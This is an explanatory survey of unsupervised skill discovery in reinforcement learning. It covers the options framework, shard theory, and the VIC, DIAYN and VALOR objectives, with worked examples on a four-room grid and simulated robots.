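# Unsupervised Skill Discovery and Skill Libraries in Learned Agents

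## Skills, options and shards

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns reusable behaviors without being told which ones to learn. A simulated robot with no task may learn to run, hop or flip over, and may later use some of those behaviors when it is given a task. For agents built on language models, a skill library is a growing store of programs or written instructions, kept outside the model's weights, that the agent searches when it needs one. In both settings, a skill is a reusable way of acting over many steps. It may be a neural network that takes a label as an extra input, a piece of code or a page of text.

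Much of the theory comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn and act on several timescales. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) sort skill discovery methods by whether the agent learns from its own experience, recordings of earlier behavior, or large pretrained models. They warn that finding a good set of skills can take more data and computation than solving one task directly. Skill discovery makes most sense for an agent that will face many tasks or can start from existing recordings or models.

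Shard theory, a separate line of thought, holds that trained agents consist of many learned pieces called shards, which particular situations activate and which then pull decisions toward something. A discovered skill somewhat resembles a shard, since it is learned and suits some situations better than others. But it could equally be a competence, meaning an ability to bring something about that has no influence on decisions until something else calls it. If all of an agent's skills are competences, what it pursues depends on the selector, which is whatever decides which skill runs now, whereas predicting an agent whose skills are shards requires accounting for the small pull of each one.

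### An agent in four rooms

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses a small example that illustrates all the basic terms. Four rooms, divided into square cells, are connected by narrow hallways. An agent occupies one cell at a time, and that cell is the state. At each step the agent takes one of four actions: up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. After every action the environment returns a number, called the reward. Here the reward is zero until the agent reaches a goal cell, where it receives +1 and the episode ends.

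A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Learning means adjusting the policy so that it collects more reward, and sooner. The usual target is the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Sutton and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a +1 that arrives ten steps late keeps about 35 percent of its worth (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The value of a state is the discounted sum that the agent can expect from there onward.

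### One policy, many skills

An ordinary policy takes only the state as input. To store several behaviors in one network, researchers add a second input, the skill variable z, and write π(a|s,z). With z = 1 the agent might head for the north hallway, and with z = 2 for the east one. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, call the policy with z held fixed a skill. At the start of each training episode, they draw z at random from a skill distribution, p(z), and keep it until the episode ends. The field uses the term more loosely. Klissarov and colleagues note that "skill" sometimes means the behavior and sometimes the label that selects it, which can be a number, a vector, a goal or even a sentence.

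Nothing so far forces z to matter. A network could ignore the extra input and behave the same way for every value of it. Mutual information measures how far that is from being the case. In words, it is the amount by which seeing the state reduces one's uncertainty about which skill is running:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, the uncertainty about the skill before observing the state. H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty that remains after observing it.

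Suppose there are four equally likely skills. Then H(Z) is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of four. If each skill stays in a different room, the agent's position identifies the skill, so H(Z|S) is zero and the mutual information is the full 2 bits. If the skills instead share two rooms, two to a room, and both skills in a room visit its cells with the same frequencies, the position only narrows the skill to two possibilities, and the mutual information drops to 1 bit. If all four skills have the same distribution over positions, the mutual information is zero.

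The quantity cannot exceed H(Z), and it does not measure how useful the skills are. Four skills that each keep the agent in a different corner of the same room also score 2 bits. As Klissarov and colleagues put it, inferring z from behavior enforces only that the different values of z are separable.

### Options

A conditioned policy doesn't specify when a skill may start or when it should stop. Sutton and colleagues define an option, written ⟨I, π, β⟩, which includes both. Here I is the initiation set, the states in which the option may start, not mutual information. π is again a policy, and β(s) is the probability that the option stops on reaching state s.

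Their example is an option for opening a door. Its policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob. Its stopping rule ends the option once the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states with a door present. In the four rooms, they build eight hallway options by hand, two per room. Each follows a shortest path to one of the room's two hallways, can start anywhere in the room or in the other hallway leading into it, and stops when the agent leaves the room.

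The initiation set determines when an option is available, but a second policy, μ, decides whether to start it. Sutton and colleagues call μ a policy over options. In each state, it gives the probability of selecting each available option. The selected option runs until β ends it, and then μ selects again. An agent could therefore see many doors without ever selecting the option to open one.

Options can speed up planning. Sutton and colleagues computed the values of all cells by repeated sweeps over the grid, with the goal in a hallway. With single-step actions, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had a value of zero after two sweeps. With hallway options, the first sweep assigned values to every cell in the rooms next to the goal, and the second covered the remaining cells. Agents with hallway options also reached the goal much faster during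 learning, even in the first episode.

The advantage depended on where the goal was, because a predefined skill makes certain behavior easy whether or not the task requires it. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, agents restricted to hallway options did worse than the others in the long run. They could only travel from hallway to hallway, so they reached the goal only by chance along the way. Agents with both hallway options and single steps did not have this problem.

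In later work, according to Klissarov and colleagues, researchers commonly let an option start in any state and stop it after a fixed number of steps, and only some methods learn rules for starting and stopping. With those defaults, the policy π(a|s,z) is the only part of the triple left to learn.

### Shards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022, first as an account of how people acquire their values and then as a way of thinking about trained networks. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* starts from their definition of a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". A computation here is something the network does between input and action. It is contextually activated if only some inputs trigger it, and downstream of reinforcement if earlier rewards produced it.

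Pope and Turner's running example is a baby drinking from a pouch of juice. The sugar triggers an innate reward signal, and learning strengthens the computations that led to the sip. When the baby later sees a pouch, those computations, the "juice-shard", activate again and the baby reaches for it. As the baby's understanding of the world improves, the juice-shard becomes directed at juice as the baby conceives of it, more than at the sweet taste or the reward signal.

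Pope and Turner describe an active shard as bidding for plans, meaning that it makes some plans more likely to be chosen. The baby has some process that produces plans, and an active juice-shard favors plans that end in juice, in whatever ways have had that effect before. If recalling the taste of juice has often tipped the baby toward a juice plan, reinforcement strengthens that kind of recall. A way of influencing plans that has never occurred isn't strengthened, however well it might have worked. Several shards can be active at once, so a baby with juice on one side and an entertaining adult on the other may go back and forth between them. The theory doesn't specify how strong each bid is or how the planning process adds the bids up.

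Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, builds shards up from simpler circuits. In his example, a baby moving at random gets a lollipop onto its tongue, and a crude learning rule reinforces the computations that were active just before. One of them might be a circuit that reaches for any red disk in the middle of the visual field. Udell calls a simple circuit like this a subshard. If crying has tended to bring the red disk within reach, crying and reaching become linked, and a typical shard is a large collection of such links. The simplest shard, though, is just a circuit that responds to a certain kind of input with a rote sequence of behavior, and Udell says that nobody should model it as an intelligent planner. He also describes large shards that anticipate one another, as when a student turns down a prestigious law school because it would feed a streak of egotism that the student's other values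 oppose.

So "shard" covers everything from a tic to something close to a political faction, and the simplest shards are very similar to options. The red-disk circuit has a set of inputs that let it start, a way of acting and a point at which it ends. But it has no μ, a separate policy that takes the red disk as input and selects reaching from a list, because the disk triggers the reaching directly.

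*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a summary written in a training program for alignment researchers, points out that the definition uses the past tense because the computations in a shard were once useful for steering toward reward but need not be useful now. If the designers replaced the reward with one that is zero everywhere, some learning algorithms would stop changing the policy, and the agent would go on behaving as before despite receiving no reward.

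Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher with reservations about shard theory, argues that one can nearly always divide a policy into fragments that are active in different contexts, even for an ideally rational agent with a single goal. Finding such fragments is therefore no evidence for shard theory over its rivals. The theory's substantive claim is that the fragments are shards of value, each directed at its own object, such as juice or candy, and not merely shards of cognition. This distinction bears directly on skills. Someone who has worked through Cantor's proof that the real numbers outnumber the whole numbers has learned a series of steps, each of which prompts the next. These steps depend on context, but none of them makes the person want anything.

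There is no agreed procedure for finding shards directly inside a network. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes recording the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's parameters, then using a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks data into a small number of recurring components) to find the directions that recur among them. Each direction would be called a shard. The proposal reports no results and lists practical obstacles, mainly the memory needed to store so many updates.

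### Four checks

There is no way to point at a shard directly, so identifying one means examining how a unit behaves and how it came about. The four checks below each test whether a skill has one element of a shard. They are derived from the definitions above and are not an established test from the literature.

The first check, *trigger*, comes from the phrase "contextually activated" and tests whether the situation itself activates the unit rather than only making it available. A hallway option is available throughout its room but does nothing until μ selects it, whereas the disk alone activates the red-disk circuit. One way to apply the check is to disable the selector, or hold its output constant, and see whether the situation still affects what runs.

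A unit has *influence* if it shifts choice when alternatives compete, which is the part of the definition that bidding explains. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* describes bidding as a competition between loosely connected subnetworks. Each becomes active to the degree that the present state resembles states that led to reward, and their activations then compete through a function such as the softmax. If two subnetworks have activations x and y, the first prevails with probability eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ), which is one half when the activations are equal and about 0.73 when x is higher by 1. A unit with influence contributes a term to this sum, while a competence only carries out the result. A reader of the same essay adds that reflexive shards may push directly for an action while others work through a planning process, so influence need not show up in movements straight away.

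The *direction* criterion is whether a unit changes its means to reach the same outcome, and the natural test is to block its usual route. The criterion derives from the claim that shards bid for plans according to where those plans lead. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes two extremes: an agent may have learned a locally sensible action for each situation without representing the result, or it may predict outcomes and search for a plan that produces a good one. Udell's rote sequence is at the first extreme. It would be a habit in the ordinary sense if the situation still triggered it after its outcome had lost all value.

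Direction is a matter of degree, and passing the test for it proves little on its own. A hallway option reaches its hallway from any cell in the room and recovers from every slip on the way, which a rote sequence could not do. But if the hallway is walled up, the option's fixed policy will keep pushing the agent against the wall. Klissarov and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a door-opening skill fails on a stuck door because the door needs an unusual push and jiggle. A better skill would find another way through, but if it waited for a selector to call it, it would still be a competence and not a motive. Direction distinguishes the pursuit of an outcome from rote behavior, but telling a shard from a competence takes trigger or influence.

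The last check, *reinforcement*, is whether past reward strengthened the unit's own tendency to activate. Udell and Noosphere89 include this in their basic account of shard theory in the Alignment Forum's wiki entry. When a shard leads to reinforcement, similar inputs become more likely to trigger it again. This check requires knowing what the training changed, which can't be determined from behavior alone.

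Reward can improve how a skill runs without making it any likelier to start. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot that learns to grasp. One learning process rewards the grasping policy whenever the robot holds the object, and a different one teaches the high-level policy when grasping is worthwhile. The second process is easy to write down for the four rooms. After an option o has started in state s, run for k steps, collected a discounted reward r and stopped in state s′, the agent updates an estimate Q(s,o) of what selecting it was worth:

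Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o)]

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. A good outcome raises Q(s,o), which makes the agent more likely to select that option in that state. The update changes the selector but leaves the three parts of the option unchanged.

An option and its entries in Q, taken together as one unit, come close to satisfying Pope and Turner's definition, because that unit responds to context, competes with others and owes its strength to past reward. Applying the criteria of trigger, influence and reinforcement therefore requires first saying what the unit includes. Even the combined unit is not a shard of value in Chan's sense. Every entry in Q estimates discounted future reward, so the entry for the north hallway does not represent any value placed on the hallway itself. If the goal moves, the agent's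 preference will change to match after further learning.

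## Learning skills by making them distinguishable

A policy conditioned on a skill label can ignore the label, so a skill discovery method has to give the agent an incentive to use it. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) proposed an approach that much later work has kept. A second network predicts the label from the agent's behavior, and the agent earns a task-independent reward when the prediction is good.

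### Variational Intrinsic Control

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) starts from the question of what an agent can bring about from a given state. An option ends when the policy takes a special termination action, and only the state in which it ends matters. Gregor and colleagues give an example of three options, where the first always ends in one state and the other two always end in another. They count these as two options because the last two do the same thing.

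If an agent picks uniformly among three labels, two of which lead to the same final state, the mutual information between label and final state is 0.92 bits. If it instead picks the distinct label half the time and splits the other half between the duplicates, the mutual information rises to 1 bit. VIC therefore learns the skill distribution and lets it depend on the starting state s₀.

There are two equivalent ways to write the mutual information between the label Z and the final state S_f:

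I(Z;S_f|s₀) = H(S_f|s₀) − H(S_f|Z,s₀)

I(Z;S_f|s₀) = H(Z|s₀) − H(Z|S_f,s₀)

The first form is high when the options end in many different states but each option's final state is predictable. Computing it requires the probability of each final state summed over all options, which is hard to get. The second form requires the probability of each label given the final state. This isn't known exactly either, but a network q can learn to estimate it through ordinary classification, because the agent produces a new labeled example every time it finishes an option.

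In each round, the agent draws an option from p(z|s₀), follows it to the end, and trains q on the result. It then computes the reward log q − log p and uses it to improve the policy and to adjust how likely it is to draw that option the next time it is in s₀.

Gregor and colleagues tried the method with 30 options in a small grid where random pushes sometimes knocked the agent off course. Different options learned to head for different parts of the grid. The algorithm worked with a simple linear model but failed with neural networks. They suspected the reward was too unstable, because it changes whenever q learns. They also saw that q predicts poorly in unfamiliar states, which discourages the agent from exploring. Holding the reward fixed for a while as the policy learned helped somewhat. Their second algorithm drops the explicit labels and treats the agent's own actions as the options.

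### DIAYN's objective

Two years later Eysenbach and colleagues got explicit labels to work with neural networks. Their method, DIAYN (for "Diversity is All You Need"), differs from VIC in three ways. The guessing network, which they call the discriminator, predicts the skill from each state rather than only the last, so the agent gets feedback at every step. The skill distribution p(z) stays fixed and uniform. The objective also rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can within each skill.

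The objective they start from is

F = I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S)

where A is the action. The first term rewards skills for visiting states that identify them. The last, with its minus sign, penalizes skills for differing in their actions within the same state. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm grasping a cup. If the cup doesn't move, an outside observer cannot tell how hard the arm is gripping, so two skills that differ only in their grip shouldn't count as different. The middle term favors randomness in the mixture of all the skills.

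I(S;Z) is again H[Z] − H[Z|S], and the other mutual information splits in the same way:

I(A;Z|S) = H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z]

After substitution, H[A|S] appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is

F = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z]

A uniform p(z) makes all skills equally likely, which maximizes H[Z] from the start. To make H[Z|S] small, the skill must be easy to infer from the state. To make H[A|S,Z] large, each skill must act randomly. These last two aims conflict when a skill operates near states that another skill visits, because a random step can take the agent into those states and make the skill unrecognizable. A skill can therefore act randomly and stay recognizable only if it keeps well away from the others, which is how DIAYN is meant to push skills apart.

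### From objective to reward

H[Z|S] depends on p(z|s), the true probability of each skill given the state, and computing that exactly would mean summing over all states and skills. DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate, q(z|s), in its place. The error this introduces always has the same sign:

E[log p(z|s)] − E[log q(z|s)] = E[KL(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s))] ≥ 0

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. It follows that

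F ≥ H[A|S,Z] + E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. A better discriminator brings the bound closer to F, and a better policy raises the bound. Both networks perform better when skills are easy to recognize, so DIAYN avoids many of the instabilities of methods that train two networks against each other.

The expectation is an average over the states the agent visits, so the agent can receive it one step at a time. This gives DIAYN's pseudo-reward:

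r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25 and −log p(z) is 1.39 (in natural logarithms) for every skill, so the reward depends only on the probability the discriminator assigns to the skill that is running.

| Probability given to the running skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.39 |

A random guess gives a reward of zero. The maximum is 1.39 nats, equal to the 2 bits in the four-room example, and a skill with a room to itself could receive it on every step. Two skills sharing a room would each receive 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The reward has no lower limit. At a probability of 0.01 it is −3.22 nats, so a skill can lose more by looking like another than it can gain by being recognizable.

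Subtracting log p(z) changes which policy is best, even though it is a constant. Because log q(z|s) is never above zero, without the constant each step could only lower the agent's total reward, and the best policy would be to end the episode as soon as possible, for example by falling over. Subtracting log p(z) makes the reward positive when the skill is recognizable enough, so the agent benefits from continuing. Eysenbach and colleagues say that this keeps the reward from going negative as long as the discriminator beats chance. That is true of the average reward, but the reward can still be negative in some states, as the first row of the table shows.

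### The training loop

Eysenbach and colleagues train the policy and the discriminator together:

1. Draw a skill z from p(z) and place the agent in a starting state.
2. Choose an action from π(a|s,z) and observe the next state.
3. Compute the reward from the discriminator's probability for z in that state.
4. Update the policy to collect more reward, and the discriminator to guess z better.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the same z until the episode ends, then draw again.

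At first the four skills behave almost identically, so the discriminator gives each a probability of about 0.25 and rewards are close to zero. Suppose the network's random initial weights make it drift left slightly more often when z = 3. The discriminator learns this and raises its probability for skill 3 to 0.3 in states on the left, which makes the reward there 0.18. The policy then goes left more often under z = 3, the discriminator gets clearer data, and the reward grows. If the initial drift had been to the right, skill 3 would have become a skill for going right.

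The reward amplifies differences between behaviors, but those differences must first come from somewhere else. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that mutual information mainly assigns behaviors to labels and does little to create them, and that DIAYN gets its behaviors from undirected random exploration.

The policy is updated with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes reward plus α times the entropy of the actions. The entropy bonus accounts for the H[A|S,Z] term. Eysenbach and colleagues set α to 0.1. In a test with a point moving around a box, a small α produced skills that traveled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. Raising α made coverage more varied, until the skills became so random that they were hard for the discriminator to distinguish.

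Although the discriminator evaluates single states, skills can overlap for part of an episode. In another test, the agent started in a hallway that opened into a large room. All the skills had to pass through the hallway, where they were hard to distinguish. They learned to do this because they could separate in the room and earn reward there.

### Dividing up a grid

Eysenbach and colleagues work out what the objective favors on an N × N grid with two skills, assuming that episodes are long enough for each skill to settle into its long-run pattern of visits. One skill wanders evenly over the top half and the other over the bottom half. The state always identifies the skill, so H[Z|S] is zero, and H[Z] is log 2, the maximum for two skills. Without the entropy term, no pair of skills can score higher.

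The proof shows only that this even division is one optimum, although the paper describes it as the only one. Dividing the grid into left and right halves scores the same, and so would two skills that each stayed in a different corner.

Only the entropy term favors covering the grid. In the middle of its territory, a wandering skill can use all four moves equally, for an action entropy of log 4 (1.39). A skill that stays in a corner can only push against the two walls, which limits its entropy to log 2 (0.69). With the entropy term at full weight, the even division is no longer exactly optimal, because a skill has to avoid moves that cross the border. Eysenbach and colleagues calculate that it falls short of the optimum by at most log(4)/(2N), which is 0.07 for a 10 × 10 grid and shrinks as the grid grows.

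Because the loss occurs at borders, the objective favors short ones, such as a cut across the narrow dimension of a long grid or a border at a doorway in a building. DIAYN would tend to divide the four rooms at the hallways, where Sutton and colleagues' handmade options also end.

### Half cheetah, hopper and ant

The main experiments used three standard simulated bodies: half cheetah (a flat two-legged runner), hopper (a single leg) and ant (a four-legged body). Without any task reward, half cheetah learned to run forward and backward at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. Hopper learned to balance, to hop in both directions and to dive. Ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line.

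Eysenbach and colleagues then scored these skills on the usual benchmark tasks, which reward moving forward. Some hopper skills earned at least 1,000 points for hopping or standing through the whole episode, whereas algorithms trained directly on the task typically reach 1,000 to 3,000. Others made the hopper fall over at once and earned less than 100. Several half cheetah skills also did well. No ant skill scored higher than an untrained ant that does nothing, which earns nearly 1,000 points for staying upright.

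Besides experiments in which a second policy strings skills together, Eysenbach and colleagues tested two ways of using a single skill, one of which was fine-tuning. They took the skill that scored best on a benchmark, copied its networks into a new agent, and continued training with the task's own reward. On all three bodies, averaged over five runs, these agents learned faster than agents starting from random weights. The comparison leaves out the steps spent on discovering the skills, on the grounds that they use few resources or that many tasks can share them. Finding the best skill also requires scoring every skill on the task. The results therefore show that a discovered skill is a good starting point, but they don't show that discovering skills first reduces the total training needed to learn one task.

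The other use was imitation. Given a recording of the states an expert passed through, the discriminator can identify the skill most likely to have produced it:

ẑ = arg max over z of ∏ q(z|sₜ)

The agent then runs that skill, with no further training. On half cheetah this worked for standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not for a handstand. The method only selects from skills the agent has already learned, so if none resembles a handstand, even the best match will be poor. In 600 further trials on simpler control tasks, the discriminator's confidence predicted well how closely the agent followed the expert. One could use it to reject a poor match before running the skill.

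Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, independently tried to reproduce the skills, with mixed results. They checked their implementation against the original and trained 50 skills on each body. Hopper again learned to stride forward, tiptoe in place and hop backward. On half cheetah, they considered none of the 50 skills meaningful. The skills held static poses for entire episodes, some lying on the body's back. Ant failed too. The discriminator could still tell the half cheetah poses apart, so training had succeeded by the measure that DIAYN optimizes.

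Božić and colleagues think the environments explain the difference. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so its skills must keep it upright to have any chance of becoming distinguishable, whereas a half cheetah that falls can lie there and keep collecting reward for its distinctive pose.

Eysenbach and colleagues had reported that their skills hardly varied from one random seed to another, and it isn't clear why the two teams' cheetahs behaved so differently. But the objective rewards a running cheetah no more than a frozen one if both are equally recognizable. Better optimization would not necessarily help. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved that, in a five-state example, even policies that exactly maximize DIAYN's objective take the one informative action at most half the time.

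### Why learned skill distributions collapse

VIC's learned distribution suits a finished set of options, where it makes sense to draw duplicates less often. During training, however, the skills are still changing. A skill that happens to become recognizable early earns more reward, so the distribution selects it more often. The policy then practices that skill more, which makes it even more recognizable, while the remaining skills get few episodes in which to improve. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, sociologist Robert Merton's term for how recognition goes to scientists who already have it.

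To demonstrate it, they took their own method and let p(z) change during training. For a given policy and discriminator, the best choice is

p(z) ∝ exp(ℓ(z))

where ℓ(z) is the average of log q(z|s) over the states that skill z visits. Suppose the discriminator gives two of the four skills a probability of 0.9 wherever they go, and the other two 0.3. After one update the clear skills would each get 37.5 percent of the episodes and the unclear ones 12.5 percent. A convenient summary is the effective number of skills, exp(H[Z]), which in this case drops from 4 to about 3.5.

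Over many updates, the effective number of skills fell much further. Eysenbach and colleagues compared a learned p(z) with a fixed one on half cheetah and two simpler tasks, starting with 50 skills. Learning p(z) cut the effective number by a factor of about ten. With a fixed p(z) it necessarily stayed at 50, because the measure reflects how evenly the agent draws its labels, not how many different behaviors it has. In the imitation trials, agents with a learned p(z) matched the experts less closely than agents with a fixed one, which is better evidence that the collapse does harm.

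This evidence comes from a reconstruction of VIC within DIAYN, not from the original experiments. Gregor and colleagues kept the distribution over options fixed and uniform in their 30-option grid experiment, as *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) also notes. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) says a fixed distribution often gives better results, but cites the DIAYN paper for this. Fixing the distribution has nonetheless become standard, and *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) still presents it as the typical choice.

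A learned distribution can work if the feedback runs the other way. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization*, train a generator to propose skills that are still improving. They estimate this from the change in a skill's value between one stage of training and the next:

Regₖ(z) = Vₖ(s₀|z) − Vₖ₋₁(s₀|z)

Once a skill stops improving, its score falls to zero and the generator moves on. With a single generator, the agent forgot skills it had already learned, so Zhang and colleagues keep several recent generators and draw from all of them. Their method learned more efficiently than its competitors and found more diverse skills. VIC's problem therefore seems to be that its rule favors skills that are already ahead, not that it learns a distribution over skills.

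### What starts a skill

DIAYN's skills fail the trigger check because a random draw activates them regardless of the state. With 50 skills, the one for running backward has a 1 in 50 chance of starting, whether the agent is facing open ground or a wall. If someone holds z at the value for that skill, the agent keeps following it in every state.

The skills do respond to states while they run, because the policy takes the current state as input at every step. In experiments by Gregor and colleagues on a four-room grid with random pushes, agents that could observe the state along the way could reliably reach about 46 different states in 25 steps, while agents that had to commit to a course in advance could reliably reach fewer than 5. But the current state only affects how a skill continues, as when a hallway option recovers from a slip, and not whether it starts.

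Discovery teaches a skill how to act but not when to run, because rewarding a skill with pseudo-reward makes certain actions more likely given z without changing the probability of drawing z. Božić and colleagues point out that DIAYN's distribution over z "has no state dependence and is never reinforced", and they regard this as a departure from the original purpose of options.

VIC as designed is closer to shard theory on this point. Its option selector, p(z|s₀), depends on the starting state, and reward makes it more likely to choose a successful option from that state again. This resembles how a shard is supposed to form, and it is also the kind of feedback behind the collapse. However, the tendency would belong to the selector, which favors recognizable options rather than any particular outcome.

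If skills don't determine when they start, it should be possible to replace the selector without retraining them. Rho and colleagues did this with simulated robots that had learned five or six skills by playing competitive games against earlier versions of themselves. The skills were rewarded both for winning and for being distinguishable. A separate policy chose among them every ten steps and needed a bonus for variety to keep it from using only a few. After training, they removed this policy and assigned each skill to a key on a keyboard. Five people, including two co-authors, used the keys to steer the robots through mazes and push a cube, tasks the robots had never done in training. With the skills unchanged, the average success rate was at least 84 percent on each task.

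*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation with a language model as the agent. During training, it draws a strategy number uniformly and puts it in a short prefix before each problem. The reward compares the probability of the model's tokens under that number with their average probability over all the numbers. The model can compute both, so the method needs no discriminator. At test time, it runs each strategy once.

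On grade-school word problems, combining this reward with one for correct answers raised the share of problems Qwen 2.5-7B solved in at least one of five attempts by 7.0 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the correctness reward alone. Llama 3.1-8B gained less, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 got worse.

Shah and colleagues also trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles. With the reward for distinct strategies, the model solved 90 percent of the puzzles in five attempts, compared with 79 percent without it. But its success rate on a single attempt was only 39 percent, about half that of the ordinary model, because the puzzles contained no trigger indicating which strategy to use.

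## Decoding skills from whole trajectories

Suppose two skills in the four-room grid follow the same loop through all the rooms, one clockwise and the other counterclockwise. DIAYN's discriminator could not tell them apart, because it receives one state at a time and a state here is only a position. Both skills visit the same cells equally often, so the best prediction in every cell is a probability of 0.5 for each skill, and the pseudo-reward is log 0.5 − log 0.5 = 0.

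Joshua Achiam, Harri Edwards, Dario Amodei and Pieter Abbeel introduced VALOR (Variational Autoencoding Learning of Options by Reinforcement) in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*. The policy turns a skill label into a trajectory, and a second network, the decoder, is trained to recover the label from the whole trajectory. If two skills followed the same loop in opposite directions, a decoder that detected the direction could identify both with certainty, and each would receive a reward of log 1 − log 0.5 = 0.69.

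### The objective and the autoencoder

VALOR follows much the same training loop as DIAYN, with a fixed distribution over labels, which the paper calls contexts. The difference is that the decoder, q(z|τ), scores the whole trajectory at once. The two networks together maximize

E[log q(z|τ)] + β H(π|z)

where τ is the trajectory, H(π|z) is the entropy of the policy's action choices added up over the episode, and β sets how much that entropy counts.

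Achiam and colleagues show that VIC and DIAYN fit the same formula. In VIC as originally tested, the decoder reads only the final state and β is zero. In DIAYN, log q(z|τ) is a sum of separate scores for each state, so it does not depend on the order of the states.

The formula also matches one from a different part of machine learning. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which an encoder e turns an input x into a code y, and a decoder d reconstructs x from y. In the variational kind, the codes are random, and the encoder pays a penalty when their distribution strays from a fixed reference distribution m. The β-variational autoencoder multiplies that penalty by β, so its objective is

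E[log d(x|y)] − β KL(e(y|x) ‖ m(y))

| β-variational autoencoder | VALOR |
|---|---|
| Input x | Skill label z |
| Code y | Trajectory τ |
| Encoder e | Policy and environment together |
| Decoder d | Decoder q |
| Reference distribution m | Trajectories of a uniformly random policy |

The match is exact only if VALOR's entropy bonus equals the penalty. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting state's probability, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. When one compares the learned policy with a random one, the first two factors are the same for both and cancel. With n actions and T steps, this leaves

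KL = T log n − H(π|z)

The four rooms environment has four actions, so T log n is 13.9 over ten steps. A policy that never varies its actions has a divergence of 13.9 from the random policy, and a fully random one has a divergence of zero. If all episodes have the same length, T log n is constant, so penalizing the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy.

### What the decoder reads

The decoder's inputs determine which differences between skills can earn reward. Achiam and colleagues withhold the actions, because an agent could otherwise use them to signal its label directly and ignore the environment. They also give the decoder only 11 equally spaced observations, which are 25 steps apart in a 250-step episode. Sampling this sparsely saves computation and favors slow, large-scale behavior over rapid jitter.

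The decoder receives only the ten changes from each of those 11 observations to the next. If an agent stands still, all ten are zero whatever its pose, so two motionless skills look the same. This is meant to make skills move, and it would remove much of the reward for the frozen half cheetahs that Božić and colleagues found. Some would remain, because an agent that drops from the usual starting position into its own distinctive pose reveals the pose in the first change. The ten changes also add up to the difference between the first and last observations, so although VALOR can reward patterns of movement, its decoder can still recognize a skill by where it ends up.

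The decoder is a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one item at a time, updating an internal memory after each. In the decoder, one LSTM reads the changes forward and another reads them backward, so that the beginning and end of the trajectory count equally.

A decoder that reads whole trajectories produces only one score per episode, which doesn't indicate which actions contributed to it. DIAYN scores every step, and it learned faster in the experiments.

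### Adding skills gradually

VIC and DIAYN usually train all K skills from the start, with equal probability. Achiam and colleagues found that this worked poorly for large K with all three methods, even when they collected enough episodes to sample each label often. Their remedy was to start with few skills and add more whenever the decoder assigned the correct label a probability of about 0.86, a threshold they call fairly arbitrary. The rule is

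K ← min(int(1.5K + 1), K_max)

where int drops any fraction. Starting from K = 2 with a maximum of 64, K takes the values 2, 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 40, 61 and 64. Without the maximum, the last step would go to 92.

The threshold stays the same as the number of skills K grows, but the task gets harder. A random guess is correct with probability 0.5 at K = 2 and 0.016 at K = 64. Meeting the threshold takes about 0.8 bits of mutual information at K = 2 and 5.8 bits at K = 64.

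The curriculum also avoids the feedback that made VIC's learned distribution collapse, because mastering a skill leads to less practice on it. All current labels remain equally likely, so when K rises from 4 to 7, each old skill's share of the episodes falls from 25 to 14 percent, and the three new skills together get 43 percent.

On half cheetah, agents with the curriculum mastered 64 skills much faster than agents that began with all 64. The curriculum generally helped VIC and DIAYN too, though not on the simplest body, a point mass moving in a plane. It did not make the behaviors more diverse in any large or consistent way. Its clearest other benefit was less variation in results between random seeds.

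Adding skills can also backfire. In *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) report that when they added skills to earlier methods during training, the new skills settled in areas that existing skills already occupied. The discriminator became less accurate, and the agent explored no new areas.

### Comparison with VIC and DIAYN

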